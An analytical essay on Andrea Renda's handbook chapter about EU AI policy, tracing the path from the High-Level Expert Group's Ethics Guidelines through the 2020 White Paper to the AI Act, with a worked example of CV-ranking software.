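# Andrea Renda's "Europe: Toward a Policy Framework for Trustworthy AI"

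## The chapter, its author and the policy it describes

*Europe: Toward a Policy Framework for Trustworthy AI* is a book chapter by Andrea Renda, a scholar of regulation at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a policy research institute in Brussels. It covers the first years of European Union (EU) policy on artificial intelligence (AI), when the EU moved from voluntary ethics guidelines towards binding rules. "Trustworthy AI" is the EU's term, which the expert group that wrote the guidelines used for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

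The chapter is the thirty-fourth of 44 in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), an 881-page volume edited by two law professors, Markus Dubber and Frank Pasquale, and a neurosurgeon, Sunit Das. It starts on page 651 and is at most 18 pages long. It ends the part on "Perspectives and Approaches", as the European chapter in a regional series that also covers the Global South, East Asia and the Middle East.

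This account of the chapter is based on its published abstract and the handbook's index. Renda's more detailed reasoning is taken from the earlier *Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Governance and Policy Challenges* (2019), hereafter "the CEPS report". The two texts overlap in subject but may not agree on every point.

### The argument

Renda starts from the EU's unusually strong emphasis on ethics and gives two reasons for it. The EU wanted to protect citizens and civil society from abuses of digital technology. It also wanted to compete by "raising the standards for access to Europe's wealthy Single Market", where a firm can sell a product in every member state once it meets EU rules.

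Ulnicane (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, read the EU's documents in much the same way. Ulnicane asked whether the EU was acting on AI mainly as a "normative power", which spreads its values, or as a "market power", which uses the size of its economy, and found the two closely intertwined. This supports Renda, but policy documents show how an institution presents its aims and are weaker evidence of which aim it would put first if the two conflicted.

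In the chapter's abstract, Renda calls the creation of an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) "one of the most peculiar steps" in the strategy. The European Commission asked this group of 52 experts to define Ethics Guidelines and to draw up "Policy and Investment Recommendations". Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presents the group as a response to the growing number of ethical questions that AI was raising. This explains why the Commission wanted guidelines, but not why it wanted outsiders to draft them. Renda probably found the step peculiar because the Commission has its own officials for drafting policy and commonly asks experts to comment, whereas here it asked people from universities, companies and civil society to draft a text about the EU's values.

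The Commission also launched the AI Alliance, a forum open to anyone. Renda writes in the abstract that it "quickly attracted several hundred participants", but in the CEPS report counts 2,656 registrations by 4 February 2019. The smaller figure may describe the forum's first weeks. The larger one is the better guide to its reach, although people who registered did not necessarily influence policy.

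Finally, Renda writes that the guidelines "are now paving the way for a comprehensive, risk-based policy framework". Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm, so medical diagnosis faces many requirements and film recommendation few. Readers can check this claim against later events more directly than any other in the abstract, but how much credit it deserves depends on when Renda made it.

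### When Renda finished the text

In February 2020, the Commission published its White Paper, a consultation document proposing binding rules for high-risk AI. Renda's phrase "paving the way" describes an existing plan if he wrote it after that date, but is a forecast if he wrote it earlier.

The index to Dubber and colleagues' book lists Ursula von der Leyen on page 652, the second page of the chapter. She first became involved in European AI policy on 16 July 2019, when she pledged to propose legislation on AI within 100 days if she became President of the Commission. It is therefore fairly clear that Renda was still working on the text after mid-July 2019, three months after the Ethics Guidelines came out.

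There is only indirect evidence for the latest date, but it suggests that the chapter was finished before the White Paper came out. The index has entries for the Ethics Guidelines (pages 654 to 661, close to half the chapter), their piloting phase and even a European strategy on AI for children, but none for the White Paper. The abstract doesn't mention the White Paper either, even in a sentence about a coming framework, where it would have been the obvious thing to mention. The production schedule also suggests an earlier date. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law announced the finished handbook on 23 June 2020, only four months after the White Paper, and a volume of 44 chapters usually takes longer than that to go from final manuscripts to printed copies.

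This evidence isn't conclusive, because indexers leave things out and an author can add a sentence at the proof stage. But Renda probably finished the substance of the chapter between July 2019 and early 2020, before the White Paper. If so, he knew about the Ethics Guidelines and von der Leyen's promise of a law, but not which uses of AI the Commission would treat as high-risk or what it would require of them. Either way, he could not have known about the AI Act, the binding regulation that the Commission proposed in 2021.

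### An assessment from inside

Renda was better placed than most to make a forecast. He signed a contribution on the Commission's AI Alliance site as both head of the CEPS unit on global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy and a member of the AI HLEG. He has been the institute's director of research since November 2023, according to CEPS.

The CEPS report came out of a parallel effort, a task force on AI that Renda chaired in 2018 and that met four times. Its members included public-policy staff from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, people from banks, insurers and telecoms firms, and a few researchers, among them two analysts from the Commission's in-house research centre. Academics came as guest speakers, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also sat on the AI HLEG. The report contains 44 recommendations, some on how to promote "lawful,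 responsible and sustainable AI" and others on policy and investment. Renda is its sole author, and it carries a notice that the views are his own and not necessarily those of the task force.

European Sources Online dates the CEPS report to 15 February 2019, two months after the AI HLEG published a draft of its Ethics Guidelines and two months before the final version. Renda, a member of the group, says the report aims to contribute to the group's work and follows a similar structure. He was therefore commenting publicly on his own group's draft while it could still be changed.

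A member of the group can see what the final document doesn't show, such as who proposed a passage, what was cut between drafts, and which vague phrases hide a disagreement. For example, EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) cites sources who said that Google's representative suggested copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations, and that other members refused.

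Renda helped to write the guidelines, and people tend to overestimate the influence of their own committees. His claim that the guidelines are paving the way for regulation may still be right, but it is worth checking against what the Commission later put into law.

EUobserver reported that Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020, and that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the dozens of corporate members of CEPS, at €15,000 a year. Renda replied that neither activity had interfered with his work on the group, that he had served as an independent member, and that Google had taken no part in choosing him for the chair. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has studied lobbying by large technology firms, told the outlet that money need not change anyone's mind. He saw the problem as self-selection, because academics who are critical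 of the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. His argument concerns advisers as a group and doesn't establish whether funding affected any one person's judgment.

Renda's writing from the time favors industry on some points but not others. In the CEPS report, he objects to the group's reliance on principles from bioethics, which can impose "excessive burdens" on AI systems unless they are weighed against proportionality. Technology companies would welcome that objection. But he also wants the guidelines to name the applications that should be prohibited and to tell users how to seek redress when a system violates their rights. Both demands would add constraints, which does not fit the view that he simply argued industry's case in the group.

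### Who makes EU rules, and in what form

Renda's chapter traces European AI policy from a parliamentary resolution to a regulation. Most of the documents in between are not binding. To follow the account, a reader needs to know what powers each EU body has.

The European Commission is the EU's executive and, with few exceptions, the only body that can propose EU legislation. Its proposals go to the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. Both can amend a proposal, and both must normally agree to it before it becomes law. The European Council is a separate body in which the heads of state or government set the EU's general direction but pass no laws.

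| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Parliament | States a position or asks the Commission to act; does not bind it to do so | Robotics resolution, 2017 |
| Communication | Commission | Announces policy; creates no duties for firms or citizens | AI strategy, April 2018 |
| Guidelines | Here, the AI HLEG | Voluntary | Ethics Guidelines, April 2019 |
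| White paper | Commission | Sets out options and invites comments | White Paper on AI, February 2020 |
| Regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Binding law in every member state, with no need for national legislation | AI Act, in force since August 2024 |

The line between voluntary and binding is less clear than it appears in the table, because a guideline can repeat what the law already requires. A company that ignores a passage on personal data, for instance, may be breaking the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the guideline itself is voluntary. Renda therefore proposed in the CEPS report that the Ethics Guidelines should begin with the principles that are "in any event mandatory" under EU law and keep them separate from voluntary good practice.

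### The run-up, to April 2018

The EU had worked on related subjects for years, funding research on high-performance computing and passing personal data laws that covered automated profiling. But Renda dates the more concrete foundations of its AI policy to 2016, when a draft resolution on "Civil Law Rules for Robotics" appeared in the European Parliament, which adopted it in 2017.

In the CEPS report, Renda criticizes Parliament's text, calling its view of AI "rather dystopian" and noting that it evokes Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* on the first page. He also has two substantive objections. Parliament suggested giving "rights and duties" to smart autonomous robots, an idea that several academics rejected in an open letter to the Commission. It also asked the Commission to consider creating an EU agency for AI, which the Commission found premature, "rightly" in Renda's opinion.

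The first objection needs a qualification. Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as one option among several and for the long run. It did not call for robots to receive legal personality immediately. Parliament was worried about who would pay when an autonomous system causes damage that nobody can trace to a particular human error. Renda takes that worry seriously, and the CEPS report has a long section on liability. He objected mostly to the remedy and the tone. He also grants that the resolution, though exaggerated, "paved the way" for a more organic approach in the Commission, and he later used much the same phrase about the Ethics Guidelines.

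The Commission focused first on industry. Its mid-term review of the Digital Single Market strategy, which Rocha dates to May 2017 in *EU policy on artificial intelligence*, stressed the importance of a leading position in AI technologies, platforms and applications. That October, the European Council (Renda writes "the Council") invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI. Meanwhile, several member states were writing their own strategies. Renda gives this as part of the reason the EU acted, since widely diverging national plans would have been a poor response to competitors as large as the United States and China.

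Ethics entered the policy separately, through a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the President of the Commission. The statement listed nine sets of values for AI, from human dignity to sustainability. Floridi and colleagues compared it with five similar documents from around the world and found 47 principles across the six, many of them overlapping. Renda called this situation a "quagmire". He argued that the EU could not add anything with one more list, and that developers would need to learn what each principle required of them in practice.

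In April 2018, after 24 member states and Norway had agreed to cooperate on AI, the Commission published its strategy in a communication, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". Renda finds its tone more positive than Parliament's. The strategy's premise was that Europe could become a leader in AI "for good and for all" because it had good researchers and start-ups, strong industries in transport, healthcare and manufacturing, and a large stock of unused industrial and public data.

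The Commission attached three commitments to this premise. It would raise investment in AI to match Europe's economic weight. It would leave no one behind in the social change AI would bring, above all in education and the workplace. And it would base new technologies on values. It pointed to the GDPR, which began to apply a month later, and to Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which names human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights.

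The strategy included both investment and values, which fits Renda's claim that the EU was pursuing protection and competitiveness together. This does not establish his stronger claim that the EU meant ethics to be a means of competing, because a strategy can include both commitments without either serving the other. The strategy also gave almost no detail on the third commitment. Article 2, for example, contains no method for testing a hiring algorithm for bias. The Commission announced in the same communication that it would set up the AI HLEG to provide such guidance, and the group began work in June 2018.

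## The Ethics Guidelines of 2019 and what they require

### How the group wrote them

The Commission chose the AI HLEG's members through an open call. They came from 28 countries, and 44% were women, according to Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission. The group included academics in ethics, philosophy, law, computer science and engineering, as well as people from consumer organizations, trade unions and companies. The Commission wanted companies in the group because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, and would do so voluntarily.

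The members had six months to produce a draft and three more to finish it, while also preparing their policy recommendations. That was tight for such a large group. Another Commission expert group, on digital technology and labor markets, also had nine months, but it had only nine members. The AI HLEG met nine times before it adopted the text. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could write a dissent instead of signing. Nobody did, although the group noted on the first page that not every member agreed with every statement.

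Outsiders took part in the consultation through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December and accepted comments for six weeks. It received more than 500, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Smuha reports that some people found the tone too negative and others found it too optimistic. Several commenters wanted advice on what to do when two principles conflict. Others objected to the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", arguing that the same standards should apply to imported systems. The group revised the text on both points and published the final version on 8 April 2019. The Commission endorsed the guidelines' seven requirements the same day.

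### From principles to a checklist

Under the final Ethics Guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with existing legislation, and an ethical one respects principles that may go further than the law. Robustness is included because a system built with good intentions can still do harm if it works badly.

The rest of the document moves from the abstract to the concrete. The first chapter derives four principles from the fundamental rights in EU and international law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system reaches its results and who answers for them. As an example of how a right leads to a practice, the AI HLEG's draft explained that human dignity implies that people should make their own choices, which is the principle of autonomy, and that autonomy requires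 informed consent.

The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an imaginary company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The software scores each CV by its similarity to the CVs of people whom employers hired in the past. The wording in that column is not the group's own.

| Requirement | Meaning | What the maker of the ranking software would do |
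|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make their own informed decisions and supervise the system | Let recruiters question and overrule a ranking |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate and reliable, resists attack and has a fallback if it fails | Check that identical CVs get identical scores and that hidden keywords don't raise them |
| Privacy and data governance | The system protects personal data, and its data are sound | Leave out data irrelevant to the job, correct errors and limit who can see the files |
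| Transparency | People can trace and understand results and know that they are dealing with AI | Log how each score came about, tell applicants that software is ranking them and explain the main reasons |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, is accessible and takes account of the people it affects | Compare results for different groups, including applicants with disabilities |
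| Societal and environmental well-being | The system's makers consider its effects on society, democracy and the environment | Ask what happens to people with unusual careers if most employers buy the same software |
| Accountability | Others can audit the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress | Open the software to auditors and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result |

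Most of this is ordinary good engineering. It gets difficult when two requirements conflict, as fairness and privacy do here. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the software, including 200 from an ethnic minority, and it shortlists 100, including eight from the minority. It has then picked 4% of the minority applicants and 11.5% of the others. This gap is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the software is biased.

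The maker can calculate those percentages only if it knows who belongs to the minority, which is sensitive information that privacy rules discourage it from collecting. If the maker leaves ethnicity out of the data, the software can still use postcodes or schools as proxies for it, and nobody can measure the result.

The AI HLEG anticipated this conflict in its draft, warning that "identifying and correcting bias might contrast with privacy protections" and advising developers to document such trade-offs. In the final version, the group added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. An acceptable trade-off probably exists for the ranking software. Its maker could ask applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily, store the answers separately from the applications and use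 them only for testing. But the maker would have to make that judgment itself, because the Guidelines provide a way of thinking about trade-offs, not rulings on particular cases.

Transparency can also conflict with robustness. If the maker of hiring software explains exactly what raises an applicant's score, applicants will claim it in their CVs whether or not it is true.

The third chapter is an assessment list of questions that developers can ask themselves about each requirement. The group had hoped to test the list on real systems before publishing it but ran out of time. Instead, it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot from June to December 2019, and collected comments through a survey, interviews and the AI Alliance. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. The group's mandate ended the same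 month, according to the European Commission.

ALTAI is a self-assessment. It may well help a company find bias in its ranking software if the company wants to, but one that would rather not know can answer the questions too favorably or ignore them.

### Renda's three levels

The December draft of the guidelines didn't separate duties from aspirations, so a developer could not tell which failures were illegal. In the CEPS report, Renda asks what happens if a system fails to meet the requirements, and calls this question the "elephant in the room". For example, he asks whether AI that nobody can explain would be unlawful, or "unethical, but still lawful".

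Renda's best example is the group's proposal that people should be able to opt out of both direct and indirect decision-making by AI. Taken literally, this would let a job applicant insist that the recruiter read every CV by hand instead of using ranking software. Renda thought such provisions would lead to "massive over-regulation" if the EU enforced them and would remain "wishful thinking" if it did not.

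His remedy, separating mandatory principles from voluntary ones, had three levels:

- **Level 1, lawful AI, is mandatory.** Developers must not design systems to harm people, discriminate against them or undermine their freedom or the democratic process. They must also protect people's safety and privacy.
- **Level 2, responsible AI, is good practice.** It includes human oversight, checks for bias at every stage of development, and more transparency than the GDPR demands.
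- **Level 3, sustainable AI, is something for the EU to encourage.** It covers systems that serve wider goals, such as lower carbon emissions, decent work and the empowerment of women. Renda would make it compulsory only in particular settings, such as public procurement.

Sorting the principles into levels is clearer than a flat list. The maker of the ranking software would know that it must obey data protection law, should explain its rankings, and might win a government contract if the software helped more people into decent jobs. The EU could also move a principle up to level 1 when it passed a new law.

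The scheme is less convincing on discrimination. Renda limits the level 1 ban to a system's design. If a developer builds software to reject women, the software itself is unlawful. If the developer had no such aim but the software "ends up unlawfully discriminating", the developer or seller is liable for the damage. He draws this line to avoid discouraging innovation, and it has some merit. Almost any ranking method will produce some differences between groups, and banning every method that does could rule out software that is less biased than the recruiters it assists.

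But hiring software is much more likely to discriminate by accident than by design. If past employers preferred men, software that imitates their choices may prefer men too. Liability helps only if somebody sues, and a rejected applicant can't see the pattern across thousands of rejections. Renda says that Europe lacks a strong litigation culture and that this helps to justify controls before a product is released. Yet he puts those controls in level 2, where they are voluntary. For this kind of product, mandatory testing would fit his reasoning better.

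On human oversight, he distinguishes three readings that people often run together:

- **A human in the loop** takes part in every decision. A recruiter would look at each application before the employer rejected anyone.
- **A human in control** can step in and correct the system in time. The recruiter would see the rankings and could change them.
- **A responsible human** answers for whatever the system does. An applicant would know whom to hold to account, even if no one had read the CV.

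Renda prefers the third as a general rule. He argues that a human in the loop makes little sense in a self-driving car and would slow down automated dealings between businesses. He makes exceptions for medical diagnosis, courts and policing, where he thinks a person may need to take part.

Hiring probably belongs with the exceptions, because a responsible human can compensate an applicant later but can't give back the job. The GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Renda counts this right as level 1, so applicants under his scheme would have more than a person to complain to. But his preferred reading is weaker than existing law in the example where most people would want oversight.

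### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft contained five principles. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. Floridi and colleagues had added explicability to adapt them to AI. Renda accepted "do no harm" as a level 1 principle, provided it concerned what developers intended, but he objected to making beneficence a core principle. Doctors are supposed to act for the patient's good, but most software exists to make money, and Renda feared that a duty to do good would rule out the "overwhelming majority" of AI systems in use, including those in advertising.

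He read the draft more strictly than its wording required. The AI HLEG listed "generating prosperity, value creation and wealth maximization" among the ways AI could do good, so a ranking program that saved employers money might have met the principle. On that reading, though, the principle would exclude almost nothing, which supports his other complaint that the draft was too vague to guide anyone.

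The final version has no principle of beneficence, although part of the idea survives in the requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Smuha lists beneficence among the group's most controversial subjects and says opinions on it often did not split by type of member, so calling its removal a victory for industry would be too simple.

The group also reduced the requirements from ten to seven, mostly by merging pairs that overlapped, such as robustness and safety. Some members of Renda's task force had complained about that overlap. They had also thought transparency and accountability overlapped, but the group kept those two separate.

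The change that looks most like Renda's work concerns the components of trustworthy AI. The draft had only two, technical robustness and "ethical purpose", which combined respect for fundamental rights, compliance with regulation and adherence to ethical principles. In the final version, the group split "ethical purpose" into "lawful" and "ethical". Two months earlier, Renda had called his own level 1 "Lawful AI" and asked for much the same separation.

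The resemblance doesn't prove that Renda was responsible. According to Smuha, many commenters had complained that the draft conflated law and ethics, and the group set up a small legal task force in response. These commenters raised the point independently of the CEPS report, which came out after the six-week consultation had ended. Renda may have argued for the change in meetings, but there is no direct evidence of this. He also got less than he wanted, because the group did not rank the seven requirements and it named lawfulness as a condition of trustworthy AI without setting out what the law requires.

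### The charge of "ethics washing"

The sharpest criticism of the Ethics Guidelines came from one of their signatories, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association in the group. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in April 2019, he called the guidelines a case of "ethical white-washing". The term "ethics washing" usually refers to using voluntary principles to put off binding law.

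Metzinger also rejected the idea of trustworthy AI itself. He called it "conceptual nonsense" in the same article, an extract of which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He argued that only humans, not machines, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. For example, people may rely on a bridge, but if it collapses, the builders have let them down, not the bridge.

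Smuha answers that the group revised the text to address this objection. The final version applies the term to the whole system around the technology, including the people who develop, sell and use it. This is a good answer, but in giving it Smuha concedes most of Metzinger's point. An applicant who trusts the ranking software is trusting the company that tested it and the employer that chose it. "Trustworthy AI" is then shorthand for AI from trustworthy organizations, and the risk is that a company will use the label to draw attention to its product and away from itself.

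The political charge depends on what happened in the meetings. Metzinger wanted the group to set "red lines", uses of AI that would be off limits whatever the benefits. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that the text was "strongly industry-dominated". Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organizations in the group, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

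The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) also agreed with Metzinger that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". He was not neutral, since he and Metzinger had jointly prepared passages that the group left out.

Pachl and Metzinger give first-hand accounts of the red lines, and these agree. AlgorithmWatch also reports the deletion of a section by Metzinger and others on the long-term risk of highly intelligent systems, but the evidence on this deletion is weaker. Smuha says that members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting and that here, too, their positions often did not match the interests they represented. Many researchers doubted at the time that such systems were realistic, so a member could oppose the section without any commercial motive.

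Smuha's replies to the broader charge vary in strength. She points out that the group had to adopt the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. But consensus also gives leverage to anyone who wants something removed, which is what Pachl describes. Smuha adds that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics of their status should have complained to the Commission. This is a fair defense of the group's members, but it doesn't defend the Commission's choice.

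Her best argument is that the group went on to publish policy recommendations in June 2019 that called on the EU to explore binding rules for the worst dangers. It also proposed considering mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. A group controlled by companies that wanted ethics in place of law would have been unlikely to publish this. The recommendations don't show that the April text was free of industry influence, but they count against the idea that the whole exercise was a way to avoid regulation.

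The Guidelines also do not settle the dispute about red lines. Renda's position was close to Metzinger's. He wanted the Guidelines to name prohibited uses, including autonomous weapons for which no human is accountable and a kidney exchange run entirely by an algorithm. He also wanted the EU to rule out social credit scoring. He treated facial recognition and predictive policing as borderline cases that needed more analysis. The final Guidelines discuss several such uses as "critical concerns" but prohibit none.

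Metzinger's verdict was milder than his headline. He called the text a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on its subject. A year later, after the White Paper, he was more disappointed with the Commission than with the group. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, an article by Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, two of the group's philosophers, appeared under the question of whether its ethicists had been only a fig leaf. The English version, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, included the complaint that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

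## From voluntary guidelines to risk-based law

### The group's second document

In June 2019, eleven weeks after the Ethics Guidelines, the AI HLEG published its Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI. Most of the 33 recommendations concern money, skills, data and research, and they include an annual "AI Awareness Day". The short part on regulation contains an idea that the Guidelines lacked.

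The Guidelines set the same seven requirements for every AI system. According to Ní Cheallacháin's *An EU Approach to AI* (2019), the group now suggested "risk classes", so that the rules for a system would depend on the harm it could do. It also asked for "red lines", called for a ban on mass scoring of citizens and advised against giving robots legal personality. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), also lists a review of all existing EU laws relevant to AI among the group's proposals.

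In the abstract of *Europe*, Renda credits the Guidelines with paving the way for a risk-based framework. The risk-based approach came more from the group's Recommendations than from the Guidelines, and perhaps as much from people outside the group. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed five levels of risk in October 2019, and the European Commission cited that proposal in its White Paper.

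Access Now, a digital rights organization whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, argued in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the Recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found "significant deficits" in how the group framed the problem and in its mix of members and expertise. He also criticized the group for overlooking the power and infrastructure behind the digital economy.

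Veale's last objection also applies to much of the later law. Regulators who sort AI by use examine each product separately, so they may check every brand of hiring software without ever asking who controls the data and computing power that all the brands rent. That limit is reasonable for a product safety law but harder to excuse in a document that was supposed to cover AI policy and investment as a whole.

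### What Renda had advised

Four months before the Recommendations, Renda had argued in the CEPS report for much less law. He preferred "monitored self-regulation", in which the Commission would publish the Guidelines, watch whether AI services followed them, and consider stronger measures only if they did not. Until then, the only mandatory rules would be the GDPR, other broad laws already in force and his level 1 principles. He opposed public certification and mandatory standards for AI.

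Renda argued against regulating every AI application because most raised no serious ethical dilemma, it was too early to know how the market would develop, and such broad rules would put European companies at a disadvantage. He also worried that a separate AI law could make companies such as banks and insurers repeat the extensive disclosures they already had to make to customers and regulators. He therefore proposed "an evolution, rather than a revolution", in which the Commission would check existing laws for gaps and overlaps before it wrote new ones.

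Renda had not asked for a comprehensive framework, so his later claim that one was on the way is unlikely to be wishful thinking. This makes the claim somewhat more credible.

### The White Paper's two-part test

The Commission didn't wait to see whether self-regulation worked. The pilot of the Guidelines' assessment list ended in December 2019, the month von der Leyen took office. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out on 19 February, before the AI HLEG had revised the list. Von der Leyen had promised legislation within 100 days, but the White Paper, published on day 80, was a consultation.

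The Commission stayed close to Renda in planning to identify specific risks and decide for each whether to amend an old law or write a new one, as Technology's Legal Edge describes in *AI outlook Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (2020). But it also proposed mandatory requirements for "high-risk" AI, which makers would have to prove they met before selling a system.

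An application would be high-risk if it met both parts of a test:

- **Sector.** Significant risks are likely in the sector. CMS's *High-risk AI*, a law firm's commentary, gives the Commission's examples as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as migration and social security.
- **Use.** The particular use is also likely to cause significant risks. It might affect someone's legal rights, threaten injury or death, or have effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

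The second part keeps the first from covering too much. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system will rarely hurt anyone, so the Commission would have left that system alone.

The test works badly for the job-applicant software from the previous section because recruitment is not a sector. Hospitals and supermarkets both hire people, so under the test alone, the same program could have been high-risk in a hospital and unregulated in a supermarket. The Commission saw the problem and named some uses as exceptions in its White Paper. According to *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the German think tank cep (unrelated to CEPS), AI for recruitment would be high-risk in every sector. Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, was another exception.

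The proposed requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. All have counterparts in the Ethics Guidelines, but societal and environmental well-being had already disappeared from the list. The Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk.

### From proposal to regulation

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal dropped the White Paper's sector test and instead listed high-risk uses, making the White Paper's exception for recruitment the general rule. It also added a category above high risk for practices it would ban.

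The proposal contains the best evidence for Renda's claim. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements from the AI HLEG's Ethics Guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had piloted. This statement alone would not prove the claim, since the Commission had an interest in making its new law look well prepared. But the requirements also match those in the Guidelines, as the table below shows.

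Parliament and the Council amended the proposal, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It defines four levels of risk. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules. A chatbot's maker, for instance, must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, as the AI HLEG had recommended in 2019. Minimal-risk systems, which include most AI, face almost no new duties.

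The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Metzinger had failed to get red lines into the Guidelines, but EU law now contains some. The Act doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, which both he and Renda had wanted to rule out, because it excludes military AI.

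The description of the Act as "risk-based" is disputed. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* gives the slogan as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". In a working paper, Ebers (2024) objects that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks, relies little on empirical evidence and uses closed categories that lawmakers defined in advance. For example, a dangerous new use that is missing from the Act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk until the Commission adds it, and the Commission can add only uses in areas the list already covers.

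These are real weaknesses, but the list lets the maker of hiring software look up its legal position before writing any code, an advantage that Ebers's alternative would partly lose. Renda's term "risk-based" is accurate in the sense that lawmakers sorted uses into classes by expected harm. No one measures the risk of each system before deciding which rules apply.

### What became of the seven requirements

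The table covers high-risk systems. The article numbers are those of the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main articles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Binding |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Binding |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Binding; the GDPR covers most of the privacy part |
| Transparency | 11–13, 26, 86 | Binding |
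| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Partly binding: makers must look for bias and ensure accessibility, but diverse design teams are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Voluntary, through codes of conduct |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 72, 73 | Largely binding, but without a right to compensation |

Five of the seven requirements are therefore binding at least in large part, fairness is partly binding, and one remains voluntary. Article 95 encourages makers of other AI systems to follow the EU's ethics guidelines voluntarily, so for most AI the Guidelines remain voluntary, as they were in 2019.

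The Act's treatment of well-being is close to what Renda wanted for his level 3. One practical argument for it is that a regulator can test whether software keeps logs more easily than whether it is good for society. But some harms appear only at the scale of society. If most employers buy the same software to rank applicants, someone with an unusual career may be rejected everywhere, even though each employer has complied with the Act.

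Renda had placed human oversight and transparency in level 2, as good practice, but the Act makes them compulsory for high-risk systems.

### The ranking software under the Act

The European Commission names CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. The Act exempts systems on the list that perform only a narrow task and pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people. Scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

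Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker must:

- identify risks to applicants' health, safety and rights, and reduce them;
- check the training data for errors, gaps and likely bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give employers clear instructions, including the system's known limits;
- design the software so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it;
- test its accuracy and protect it against errors and attacks;
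- run a quality management system, assess the product's conformity with the Act and register it in an EU database;
- monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents.

The employer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to exercise it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision.

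The Act also settles the conflict between fairness and privacy that the Guidelines left to developers. Under the 2024 text, the maker of a high-risk system may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when nothing else will work. The maker must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

Makers of hiring software still carry out the conformity assessment themselves, much as they would have filled in ALTAI, the group's checklist, under the voluntary system. But authorities can now demand the documents and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers give makers a reason to check for bias even if they would rather not know about it.

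### Liability

The Act punishes companies but does not compensate the people they harm. Renda gave compensation more attention than almost any other subject in his chapter on regulation. He recommended "relative strict liability", especially for consumer products. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. "Relative" means that the company keeps some defenses, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm when the product went on sale.

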